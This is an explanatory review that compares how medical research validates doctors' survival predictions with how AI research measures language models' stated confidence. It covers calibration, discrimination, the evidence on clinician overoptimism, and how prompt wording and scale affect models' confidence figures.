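# Using clinical prognosis validation methods to assess language models' stated confidence

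## Stated confidence and survival estimates: what is being compared

A doctor estimates that a patient with advanced cancer has a 60% chance of being alive in 30 days. A language model answers that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and adds "90% confident". Each figure is a probability attached to a single case, and researchers in both fields need a way to judge such estimates. Medical researchers have long compared doctors' predictions with dates of death, and in the past few years AI researchers have begun to compare models' stated confidence with whether their answers were correct.

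A survival estimate is a clinician's own prediction of how long a patient will live, made without a formula. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (Chu, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) divides these predictions into two formats. A temporal estimate gives a length of time ("six weeks"), while a probabilistic estimate gives a chance of being alive at a set date ("60% at 30 days"). Only the probabilistic format resembles a language model's stated confidence, which is the probability the model gives, in words or digits, that its answer is correct. Much of the AI literature calls this "verbalized confidence".

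A single case cannot show whether an estimate like 60% or 90% was right. If the patient dies on day 12, the doctor may still have been right, because a 60% chance of survival leaves a 40% chance of death. Similarly, the fact that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 does not show whether the model should have put 90%, 70% or 99% on that answer. A single case can prove an estimate wrong only if the estimate was 0% or 100%. Chu and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of weather forecasters who give a chance of rain. They also describe a study in a palliative care unit that tried to score estimates one at a time. It counted an estimate as accurate if the clinician gave a 70% or higher chance of survival and the patient lived, or 30% or lower and the patient died. Under that rule, the doctor's 60% is inaccurate whatever happens to the patient, and a doctor whose "70%" patients survive exactly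 70% of the time is marked wrong on three patients in ten.

Testing a stated probability requires many cases. Suppose the doctor gives each of ten patients a 60% chance of being alive at 30 days, and only four are. This is weak evidence against the doctor's estimates, because even if 60% were exactly right for each patient and their outcomes were independent, four or fewer would survive about one time in six. If the doctor gives the same estimate to a hundred patients and only forty survive, the evidence is much stronger, because under the same assumptions a result that low would occur less than once in ten thousand times. The same arithmetic applies to a model that states 90% confidence in each of many answers.

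### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two properties researchers look for in a set of probabilities. It is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 200 answers and 180 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 140 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank the cases where the event happens above the cases where it does not. If five of ten patients will survive the month, a doctor who gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is perfectly calibrated, but the estimates don't show who is in more danger. A second doctor gives 55% to each of the five who will live and 45% to each of the five who will die. This doctor ranks the patients perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the estimates are much too close to 50%.

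*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated an exact model counterpart of the first doctor, a forecaster that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 when half of all answers are correct. Its calibration error was zero, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Conversely, halving every percentage a forecaster gives ruins its calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, points out that reporting guidance for clinical prediction separates calibration from ranking because a good AUROC does not show whether the percentages are accurate.

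### How stated confidence became something to measure

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Earlier work on calibration used these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty about the wording of a claim rather than about the claim itself. If a true answer can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even though the model would almost always give that answer. A false claim can also have high token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it but the whole sentence is false.

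Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its confidence out as text. The training set held about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledged that this was crude, because "10 × 10 = 100" could carry a low label if GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications. They then tested the model on unfamiliar kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers, the stated figures had a Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, at 0.10 against 0.16. The experiment showed for the first time that a model can put a reasonably calibrated figure into words, though it did not settle which signal is best.

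A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, dropped the special training and prompted commercial chat models for a probability. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. For GPT-3.5 on a set of science exam questions, the ECE was 0.256 using what they called the model's conditional probabilities and 0.234 using a single stated probability. It fell to 0.065 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Most of the gain on these questions therefore came from the wording of the prompt. With the open model Llama 2, the advantage was less consistent.

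Xiong and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts on five models, including GPT-4. The stated figures mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which is similar to how people express confidence. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy at each confidence level was far below the stated figure. They also compared asking a model for its confidence to a patient asking a doctor how confident the doctor is that an operation will succeed.

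A third signal is agreement between repeated samples. If a model gives the same answer in eight of ten responses to a question, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. Tian and colleagues estimated their "conditional probabilities" this way, from ten samples per question, because companies often do not release token probabilities. Their main comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement and 0.037 for a signal read from inside the model. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the figures came from somewhat different sets of questions. But agreement was more than twice as good as stated confidence on the part of the Brier score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

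Stated confidence has a practical advantage over the other two measures because the user sees it. It can be obtained from a single response without access to the model's internals, and a layperson can understand it. In these respects it is like the prognosis a doctor gives a family.

### The mapping, and where it fails

The parts of a prognosis study correspond to the parts of a confidence evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers.

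| Prognosis study | Evaluation of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Patient | Question |
| Doctor | Model |
| Chance of being alive at a set date | Probability that the answer is correct |
| Death by that date | Answer graded wrong |
| Hospital | Benchmark |
| Date of death | Answer key |

Even in the last row, the comparison is only approximate. A date of death is about as certain as an outcome can be, whereas an answer key may list only one of several correct phrasings. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to decide whether a response meant the same as the listed answer, so the recorded outcomes could be wrong.

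More fundamentally, a doctor estimates the probability of an event, while a model's stated confidence is usually about its own answer. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, collected both kinds of number. They gave ChatGPT and two intensive care specialists the records of 216 patients who had bled around the brain, and asked for the risk of a later loss of blood supply to brain tissue. ChatGPT had to give the probability of this complication and, separately, its confidence in that estimate, each from 0 to 100. Researchers can score the probability the same way they score a doctor's. The confidence is harder to interpret. If the model puts the risk at 35% and its confidence at 80%, the patient then either has the complication or does not, and neither outcome makes "35%" correct. Researchers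 must turn the risk into a yes-or-no prediction before they can check the confidence against whether the prediction was correct. Ay and colleagues report that about a quarter of the high-confidence predictions were wrong.

The two forecasts are about different things, so they can go wrong in different ways. Overoptimism means predicting a better outcome than occurs, such as longer survival. Reviews find that doctors' survival estimates tend to be overoptimistic, though by amounts that vary widely between studies. Overconfidence means stating a higher probability of being right than the share of answers that are right. A doctor who is 95% sure when predicting that a patient will die within the month, but is right in only 70% of such cases, is both overconfident and too pessimistic. The two errors are distinct, although they look alike in the table because it pairs survival with a correct answer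 and the mistake in both columns is too high a percentage. Survival is good for the patient whatever the doctor predicted, while a correct answer is good only in the sense that the model got it right. If doctors are overoptimistic because they hope the patient will live, that explanation doesn't obviously apply to a model answering trivia.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence in this sense. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, since superseded, average confidence was 88% and 79% of answers were correct, although most models were underconfident on easy question sets. One of the tests, LifeEval, is close to a prognosis study. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues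 took the true probability from US Social Security Administration life tables, which give the share of people who die at each age, rather than from following patients. For the 1-year window, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

LifeEval shows that overoptimism and overconfidence can occur separately. A guess that an 80-year-old man will die at 99 is overoptimistic for most such men, whatever the stated confidence. A guess of 82 can be overconfident even though it is, if anything, pessimistic. The test also shows why a doctor's task is difficult, since a life table describes everyone of a given age and sex, but the doctor has to estimate how long a particular patient will live.

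Doctors can also affect what they predict. Chu and colleagues note that patients use a prognosis to decide about treatment and to plan their care. A doctor who expects death within weeks may advise against another round of chemotherapy, and that decision could lengthen or shorten the patient's life. The prediction then helps cause the outcome that researchers later use to judge it. When a language model writes "90%" after an answer, the figure doesn't change whether that answer is correct. This separation is clearest when the model has already answered before it is asked for its confidence. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six models answer medical exam questions, then used a second prompt to ask for a rating of the answer from 0 to 100. If one prompt asks for both the answer and the rating, the request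 for confidence could in principle change the answer.

The last difference is an advantage for the AI researcher. A patient lives or dies only once, but a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each time with no memory of earlier attempts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew 50 responses to each training question and computed the share that were correct. If 35 of the 50 are right, the model has a measured success rate of 70% on that question, and a researcher can compare its stated confidence with that rate. Doctors can't measure a rate like this for a single patient. But repetition shows only how much the model's output varies. Wang and colleagues built their confidence targets from these results, and 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many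 questions every time or never. A model that gives the same wrong date in all 50 responses is perfectly consistent and has a success rate of zero. A thousand responses to one question are also not equivalent to a thousand patients, because they don't show how accurate the model's percentages will be on the next question, so an evaluation still needs many different questions.

Researchers have already brought some practices from medicine to AI. Boie and colleagues cite a medical journal's guide to clinical prediction models when they define calibration, then measure it with ECE, the usual machine-learning metric. Ay and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for prediction studies that use language models. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) borrows from the neighbouring field of clinical assessment, where practitioners check that a person's pattern of responses is interpretable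 before they interpret it, and applies the same check to models' confidence. None of these works applies the whole design of a prognosis study, from the choice of patients to the follow-up, to a model's confidence in its own answers. Doing so is still a proposal that combines ideas from two literatures.

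## How accurate doctors' survival estimates are

Most studies of temporal estimates, such as "six weeks", find that doctors overestimate how long dying patients will live. Doctors' reputation for overoptimism comes mostly from these studies. In two large studies of probabilistic estimates, however, the average stated chance of survival was close to the share of patients who survived.

### Evidence of overoptimism

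Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed patients who entered five Chicago hospice programmes during 130 days in 1996. When they learned of each admission, they telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not to the patients. Christakis and Lamont could match 468 estimates, from 343 doctors, to a date of death. The median survival was 24 days.

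An estimate counted as accurate if it was within about a third of the actual survival time. For a patient who lived 30 days, that means an estimate between 20 and 40 days. By this rule, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. Even when anything from half to double the actual time counted as accurate, only 34% were accurate and 55% were too long. On average, the predicted time was 5.3 times the actual time.

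*A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) pooled data on individual patients from eight studies, including the cancer patients from Chicago. Across 1,563 pairs of predicted and actual survival times, the median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29 days. Doctors were right to within a week in 25% of cases. They overestimated by at least four weeks in 27% and underestimated by at least four weeks in 12%. The median prediction was too long in seven of the eight studies. In the other, a British study of 42 patients, the median prediction was 81 days and the median survival was 120. Glare and colleagues decided against a full meta-analysis because the results differed so much between studies, and they judged all eight studies to be biased to some degree.

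*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) is a broader review, covering 42 studies and more than 12,000 estimates. It included nurses and other staff as well as doctors, and patients with diseases other than cancer. In studies where clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, their accuracy ranged from 23% to 78%. The number of options doesn't explain this range. In two studies that offered only two options, clinicians were right 78% of the time in one and 32% in the other, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

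Among studies where clinicians estimated a length of time, White and colleagues counted thirteen with a median overestimate and five with a median underestimate. Two entries in their table appear to be wrong, but the errors cancel out in the count. The table lists a 2005 study from a Toronto radiotherapy clinic as an underestimate of 86 days. *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction* (Razvi and colleagues, 2018), which repeated that study at the same clinic, describes the earlier result as an overestimate of 12.3 weeks, or 86 days. The table also lists the British study as an overestimate, because it gives the median survival as 21 days instead of 120.

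White and colleagues found no profession that was consistently better than the others at estimating survival. Seventeen studies compared groups of clinicians, and seven of these found no difference. The rest had conflicting results. In one, oncologists and nurses were more accurate than general practitioners, while the data from another slightly favoured general practitioners over hospital doctors. More experienced doctors did better in two studies, but experience made no difference in several others.

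Newer studies of cancer patients have also mostly found that predictions were too optimistic. Chu and colleagues list a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in which 45% of predictions were too long and 20% were too short. In the repeat study in Toronto, four radiation oncologists predicted a median of 28.5 weeks for 172 patients, whose median survival was 12.9 weeks. *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival* (Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,776 predictions made by staff from eleven disciplines at a Canadian cancer centre between 2010 and 2014. The median prediction was 180 days and the median survival was 122 days. Of the predictions, 47.1% were too long and 22.2% were too short.

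Palliative care physicians did better than most of the other groups in the Canadian study. They predicted survival to within 30 days or 30% of the actual time in 40.6% of cases, compared with 21.3% for pharmacists. But the two groups worked in different clinics and saw different patients, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

### Evidence against a general bias

Lamont and Christakis argued in a 1999 review that physicians make large and systematically optimistic errors. Zhong and Lynn (1999), in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, responded by reanalysing data on 1,757 patients from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill patients in five US teaching hospitals. These patients had advanced colon cancer, advanced lung cancer, or cancer with the failure of several organs. The SUPPORT researchers had asked 484 physicians to estimate the patients' chances of surviving two months and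 six months. For both periods, the physicians' mean estimate was "virtually identical" to the share of patients who survived.

Zhong and Lynn also compared the physicians' survival estimates with those of a statistical model that Knaus, Harrell and colleagues built from patients' diagnoses, ages and physiological measurements (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995). When the two estimates differed substantially, the physician's was equally likely to be higher or lower than the model's.

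Doctors' average estimate can match the actual survival rate even when their individual estimates are wrong. If they give one group of patients an 80% chance of survival and another group of the same size a 40% chance, and 60% of each group survive, the average estimate of 60% is exactly right but each group's estimate is off by 20 points. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in SUPPORT, where the physicians' mean estimate for each of the three diagnoses differed from actual survival by up to 9%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that the physicians were not generally too optimistic about these patients, but it doesn't show that their individual estimates were accurate.

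Even estimates of survival time are not always overoptimistic. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) collected oncologists' estimates for 102 patients with incurable cancer who had recently been referred to them at a cancer centre in Sydney. The oncologists estimated how long 50% of similar patients would survive. Exactly half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated, as expected if the estimates are unbiased. Only 29% of the estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, but the misses were split almost evenly between too long and too short. The oncologists recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, and these may have been the easier cases.

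The largest set of estimates of survival time comes from London, where clinicians enter a likely prognosis into a shared record for people who may be near the end of life. In *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, Orlovic, Droney and colleagues (2023) analysed 98,187 of these records and found that 23% of predictions were too long and 15% too short. This difference is not clear evidence of overoptimism, because more than half of the predictions were in the top category, a year or longer, where a prediction can only be wrong by being too long.

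According to the counts in the paper, 12,647 predictions of "weeks" or "months" were too long and 14,223 were too short. In these predictions, the clinicians tended to be too optimistic about people with cancer (7,596 too long, 4,585 too short) and too pessimistic about people with other conditions (5,051 too long, 9,638 too short). The exact counts depend on definitions that Orlovic and colleagues chose afterwards, such as 60 to 364 days for "months".

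### Both patterns in the same study

The studies above differ in their patients, doctors and questions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) allows a closer comparison because the clinicians gave both temporal and probabilistic estimates for the same patients. The data come from the second Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS2), which recruited 1,833 adults with incurable cancer at 27 sites in England and Wales between 2016 and 2018.

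For each patient, a doctor and a nurse independently predicted survival of "days" (up to 13 days), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) or "months" (two months or longer). If they disagreed, they discussed the patient and agreed on an answer. Each also estimated the probability that the patient would be alive after 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. The agreed predictions compare with actual survival as follows.

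| Agreed prediction | Lived for days | Lived for weeks | Lived for months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 154 | 28 | 6 | 188 |
| Weeks | 215 | 321 | 160 | 696 |
| Months | 36 | 252 | 659 | 947 |

The clinicians' predictions were right for 1,134 patients (62%), too long for 503 and too short for 194. The clinicians look overoptimistic. The number of patients they predicted would live only "days" was less than half the number who died within that time.

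The probabilities show no such bias. On average, the doctors were slightly too pessimistic at all six dates. Their mean probability of survival was 83.2% at 7 days, when 86.3% of patients were alive. At 30 days the mean was 58.2% and actual survival was 60.3%, and at 60 days the mean was 43.1% and actual survival was 43.2%. The nurses' means were similarly close, at 59.8% for 30 days.

The two results are compatible, because a clinician who has to choose a category can't express doubt. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients and correctly believes that each has a 60% chance of living for at least two months. If asked for a category, the doctor does best to choose "months" for all 100. Forty of them die sooner, so forty predictions are too long and none is too short. If the doctor instead gives a probability, it is 60% each time, which matches the proportion who survive. In PiPS2, "months" was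 the most common outcome, so choosing the likeliest category would tend to produce predictions that were too long, whereas in a group where most patients died within days it would tend to produce ones that were too short.

Predictions still lean towards optimism when the categories are narrower, but less so. The PiPS2 doctors also placed each patient in one of ten narrower bands, from a week or less to more than twelve weeks. In the published table, 753 of these predictions were too long and 465 were too short. That is a ratio of 1.6, compared with 2.6 for the predictions that doctors and nurses agreed on using three broad categories.

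The same distinction applies to language models. If a model's stated confidence is 60% on each of 100 questions, and it has a 60% chance of being right on each, its confidence is accurate even though about 40 of its answers will be wrong. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model was overconfident. Michael and colleagues compared models' average confidence with their overall accuracy, which is the same calculation as the comparison of means in PiPS2. It has the same limitation, since errors in opposite directions cancel. Stone and colleagues note that their averages draw on hundreds of clinicians and may reflect the "wisdom of crowds" more than the accuracy of any one estimate.

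### How the choice of summary changes the size of the bias

Christakis and Lamont's factor of 5.3 is the mean, across patients, of predicted survival divided by actual survival. This mean gives great weight to patients who die very soon. If a doctor predicts 24 days for three patients who live 4, 24 and 144 days, the median prediction matches the median survival. But the three ratios are 6, 1 and about 0.17, and their mean is 2.4. A prediction six times too long raises the mean far more than one six times too short lowers it.

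This happened in Chicago, where the predicted time averaged about eight times the actual time among the 251 patients who died within 30 days, but only about 0.7 times among the 38 who lived for more than 180 days. (The paper's table labels these figures as percentage overestimates, but they are consistent with the overall factor of 5.3 only as ratios.) Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because any group of patients who died early will include many who died earlier than anyone could have expected.

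A ratio of medians is less sensitive to extreme cases. For the Chicago cancer patients, Glare and colleagues give a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24 days, a ratio of about 3.2. This is still a large overestimate, so averaging alone does not explain the bias in Chicago. In the pooled data from all eight studies, the medians are 42 and 29 days, a ratio of about 1.4. The pooled ratio is lower because it includes other doctors and patients. About two-thirds of the pooled patients came from three Italian studies, where the ratio was only about 1.3.

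The share of "accurate" estimates can mislead too. Stockler and colleagues found that survival in their Sydney patients closely followed an exponential distribution. With a median of 12 months, half of the patients are alive after a year, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. Survival times are so spread out that few patients die near the median. If a doctor knew the exact median for such a group and gave it as the estimate for every patient, just under a quarter of the estimates would pass Christakis and Lamont's within-a-third rule, which is not far above the Chicago doctors' 20%.

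The Chicago result is therefore better evidence of bias than of unusually poor precision. A doctor who always gave the correct median would be too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic, but the Chicago doctors were too optimistic almost four times as often as they were too pessimistic. The looser rule, under which an estimate counts as accurate if the patient lives between half and double the predicted time, is more informative about their accuracy. If survival times follow an exponential distribution, a doctor who always gave the correct median would meet this rule for about 46% of patients. In Chicago, 34% of estimates met it, compared with 61% in Sydney.

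It is also unclear what a doctor means by "six weeks". In an exponential distribution, a few patients live much longer than the rest, so the mean is 1.44 times the median and 63% of patients die before reaching it. If doctors answered with something like the mean, their estimates would exceed the median by about as much as in Glare and colleagues' pooled data, even if the doctors weren't optimistic. Stone and colleagues suggest that clinicians may instead usually give an upper limit, so that "three weeks" means the patient will probably die within three weeks. Nobody knows how much of the recorded overoptimism comes from such differences in meaning, but the Sydney oncologists, who were asked for the median, showed no overall bias.

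### Possible explanations for the differences

Zhong and Lynn suggested that physicians may predict the risk of death by a certain date more accurately than they predict when death will occur. SUPPORT and PiPS2 both fit this idea. Hui, Kilgore and Nguyen (2011), in *The Accuracy of Probabilistic Versus Temporal Clinician Prediction of Survival*, tested it directly by asking doctors and nurses for both kinds of prediction, and found the probabilities more accurate. But they judged the two kinds by different rules, and the rule for probabilities may have been easier to satisfy. A length of time had to be within a third of the actual survival, while a probability had to pass the 70%-or-30% rule that Chu and colleagues recount.

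Probabilities can also be biased. Chu and colleagues describe a US study in which oncologists estimated the chance that each of 263 patients with advanced cancer would survive two years. By that study's scoring rule, 62% of the estimates were accurate and 26% were too pessimistic, leaving 12% that were too optimistic. So the evidence that asking for probabilities removes overoptimism is at most suggestive. Unlike temporal estimates, though, probabilities don't require the doctor to reduce a wide range of outcomes to one length of time, or the researcher to guess what that length of time means.

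Zhong and Lynn also proposed that errors are proportionately larger when patients are very close to death. This is partly arithmetic, since an estimate that is ten days too long is six times the truth for a patient who lives two days, but only 10% too high for one who lives 100 days. Closeness to death explains the bias itself less well. The median survival in PiPS2 was only 45 days, yet the mean probabilities were accurate. In Hui and colleagues' study, the median survival was 12 days and the doctors' median temporal estimate was 14 days. Patients in the Canadian study by Shahzad and colleagues lived for a median of four months, and predictions were still too long more than twice as often as too short.

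Another difference is that the SUPPORT patients were in hospital, while the Chicago patients were entering hospice care. The way patients come to enter a hospice can itself make their doctors look overoptimistic. But a palliative setting doesn't always lead to biased estimates, because most of the PiPS2 patients were in inpatient palliative care units. Stockler and colleagues point out that many of the Chicago doctors were generalists with less experience of advanced cancer, whereas those in their own study were all oncologists. Specialist training doesn't fully explain the difference either, because radiation oncologists in Toronto made large overestimates.

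A more personal explanation is that doctors become attached to patients and don't want to admit that those patients are dying. Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary published with the Chicago study, recognised this in her own practice. Christakis and Lamont found that doctors made more errors about patients they had known for longer, but in the example they give, each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly *pessimistic* estimate by 12%. Hope can't explain that increase, though attachment might distort a doctor's judgement in some other way. Doctors who described themselves as optimists were also not noticeably less accurate.

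In PiPS2, 67% of the doctors' estimates were for patients they had known for less than a week. Stone and colleagues think this may have made the estimates more accurate, but they don't report whether doctors who had known their patients for longer did worse. In one study in White and colleagues' review, the length of the relationship made no difference to accuracy.

None of these explanations accounts for all of the results. Across several countries and decades, doctors have often overestimated how long patients with advanced cancer will live. But overoptimism is not a fixed trait of doctors. The Sydney oncologists were unbiased, the London clinicians were often too pessimistic about patients without cancer, and the average probabilities in SUPPORT and PiPS2 were close to the observed survival rates.

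### Ranking patients

Doctors are more consistently good at ranking patients by survival than at estimating how long each will live. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship, was 0.60 in both Glare and colleagues' pooled data and Sydney. Even in Chicago, where the estimates were far too long, it was 0.50 for the cancer patients. In the London records, patients with a prognosis of "days" survived a median of 4 days, compared with 24 days for "weeks", 146 days for "months" and 639 days for a year or more.

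Doctors' estimates also contain information that standard clinical measurements miss. For 981 patients, Glare and colleagues compared the doctor's estimate with clinical factors such as general functioning, loss of appetite and breathlessness. The doctor's estimate alone explained 51% of the variation in survival (on a logarithmic scale), while the clinical factors explained 35%. Together they explained 54%, so the factors added little to the doctor's estimate. In SUPPORT, physicians ranked patients as well as the statistical model did, and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.82, from 0.78 for the model alone. In the pooled data, however, predictions of more than six months had no predictive value.

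When doctors rank patients well but overestimate their survival, a simple remedy is to divide every estimate by a constant. This keeps the patients in the same order, but it corrects the average error only if the bias is the same across groups. Dividing by 3.2 would have lowered the median prediction for the Chicago cancer patients to their actual median survival of 24 days. In the Italian studies, it would have lowered a median prediction of 42 days to 13, for patients whose median survival was more than a month.

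## How the confidence question is asked

In PiPS2, the same clinicians looked overoptimistic when they chose a category and unbiased when they gave probabilities, though only the form of the question had changed. Language models' stated confidence is at least as sensitive to how researchers ask for it. The wording, the scale, the timing of the question and the text the model sees when it replies can each change the number.

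### When to ask, and what the model sees

A researcher can ask for confidence before the model answers, together with the answer, or afterwards. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives prompts for asking before and after. The first contains only the question and an instruction to estimate the chance of success without solving it. The second contains the question, the model's own answer, and an instruction to estimate the probability that this answer is correct. A model could reasonably give 60% before answering and 95% after if the problem turned out to be easy.

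*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence given with the answer to confidence given afterwards. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions from TriviaQA. DeepSeek answered 91% of them correctly. When it gave its confidence with the answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029. When a second prompt asked about the same answers, its average confidence was only 78% and its ECE was 0.133. For Claude, asking afterwards made calibration slightly worse and ranking slightly better, but these differences could be due to chance because Claude made only eight errors.

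A model can also rate an answer that someone else supplies. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points. The models also gave 4.4 points more confidence to their own wrong answers than to other models' wrong answers, although the prompt did not identify the author. A test on supplied answers may therefore not show how a model rates its own.

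### Figures at the top of the scale

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small models state high confidence regardless of the answer. Cacioli registered the predictions in advance, then asked seven open models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. Yet five of the seven models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly.

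The figures were still slightly informative, with AUROC ranging from 0.53 to 0.68, and questions that more models got wrong tended to receive lower average confidence. Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories in place of percentages, but accuracy in those five models then fell below 5%. This may be because the published prompt includes an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer.

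Larger models also usually give one of a few high numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 answered 95 on 42% of questions, and Gemini answered 100 on 68%.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. When they raised its lower end to 60, the models kept writing numbers near 100, even though 95 on that scale is equivalent to only 87.5 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual one for every model. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 on their measure of how much usable information the confidence retains, where 1 is ideal. They also report that Gemini's confidence ranked its answers well, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that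 it was right on 79% of the answers it marked 100, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. The evidence that the models' numbers cluster near 100 is stronger than the evidence for the small gain from a new scale.

High confidence is appropriate when a model is nearly always right, so the choice of questions matters too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt defined 100 as certainty and 25 as a random guess. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale, and its answers were more often right when its stated confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which mostly gave 100 in Dai and Wang's test, tied with Claude for the best Brier score, 0.103. Saturation therefore depends on the questions and the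 prompt as well as the model.

### Rewording the question

A good measure of confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes and change when the answer's meaning changes. Xia and colleagues tested both properties in 11 models, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, such as changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied when the answer kept its meaning. They also sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers with different meanings.

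Stated confidence was very steady under rewording, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point on science questions. But it also varied little with the answer. It differed by only about three points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, and by about seven points more on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects. Some insensitivity is appropriate, since two different wrong answers may both deserve 10%. Still, a model that always writes 95 would be perfectly steady, so steadiness alone is no evidence of a good measure.

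Xia and colleagues changed the instruction to answer, but rewording the confidence question itself has a larger effect. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in two other ways, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. For Claude, some of this movement may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers could not turn off its random sampling.

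Adding new content to the prompt can change the results further. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked models to judge other texts, for instance whether a summary was faithful to its source, and to state their confidence in the verdict. One version of the prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version reduced the calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept their accuracy under the longer prompt, while older ones lost some. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore favor one generation over another.

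### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Researchers often ask whether stated confidence is better than the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang showed that the result can depend on what text comes before the answer when they compute those probabilities. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only this text. In one version it was the question alone, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer.

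Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the full prompt. Stated confidence averaged 0.70 throughout, which was higher than the token probabilities after the bare question but lower after the full prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original difference of 0.304, and changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models.

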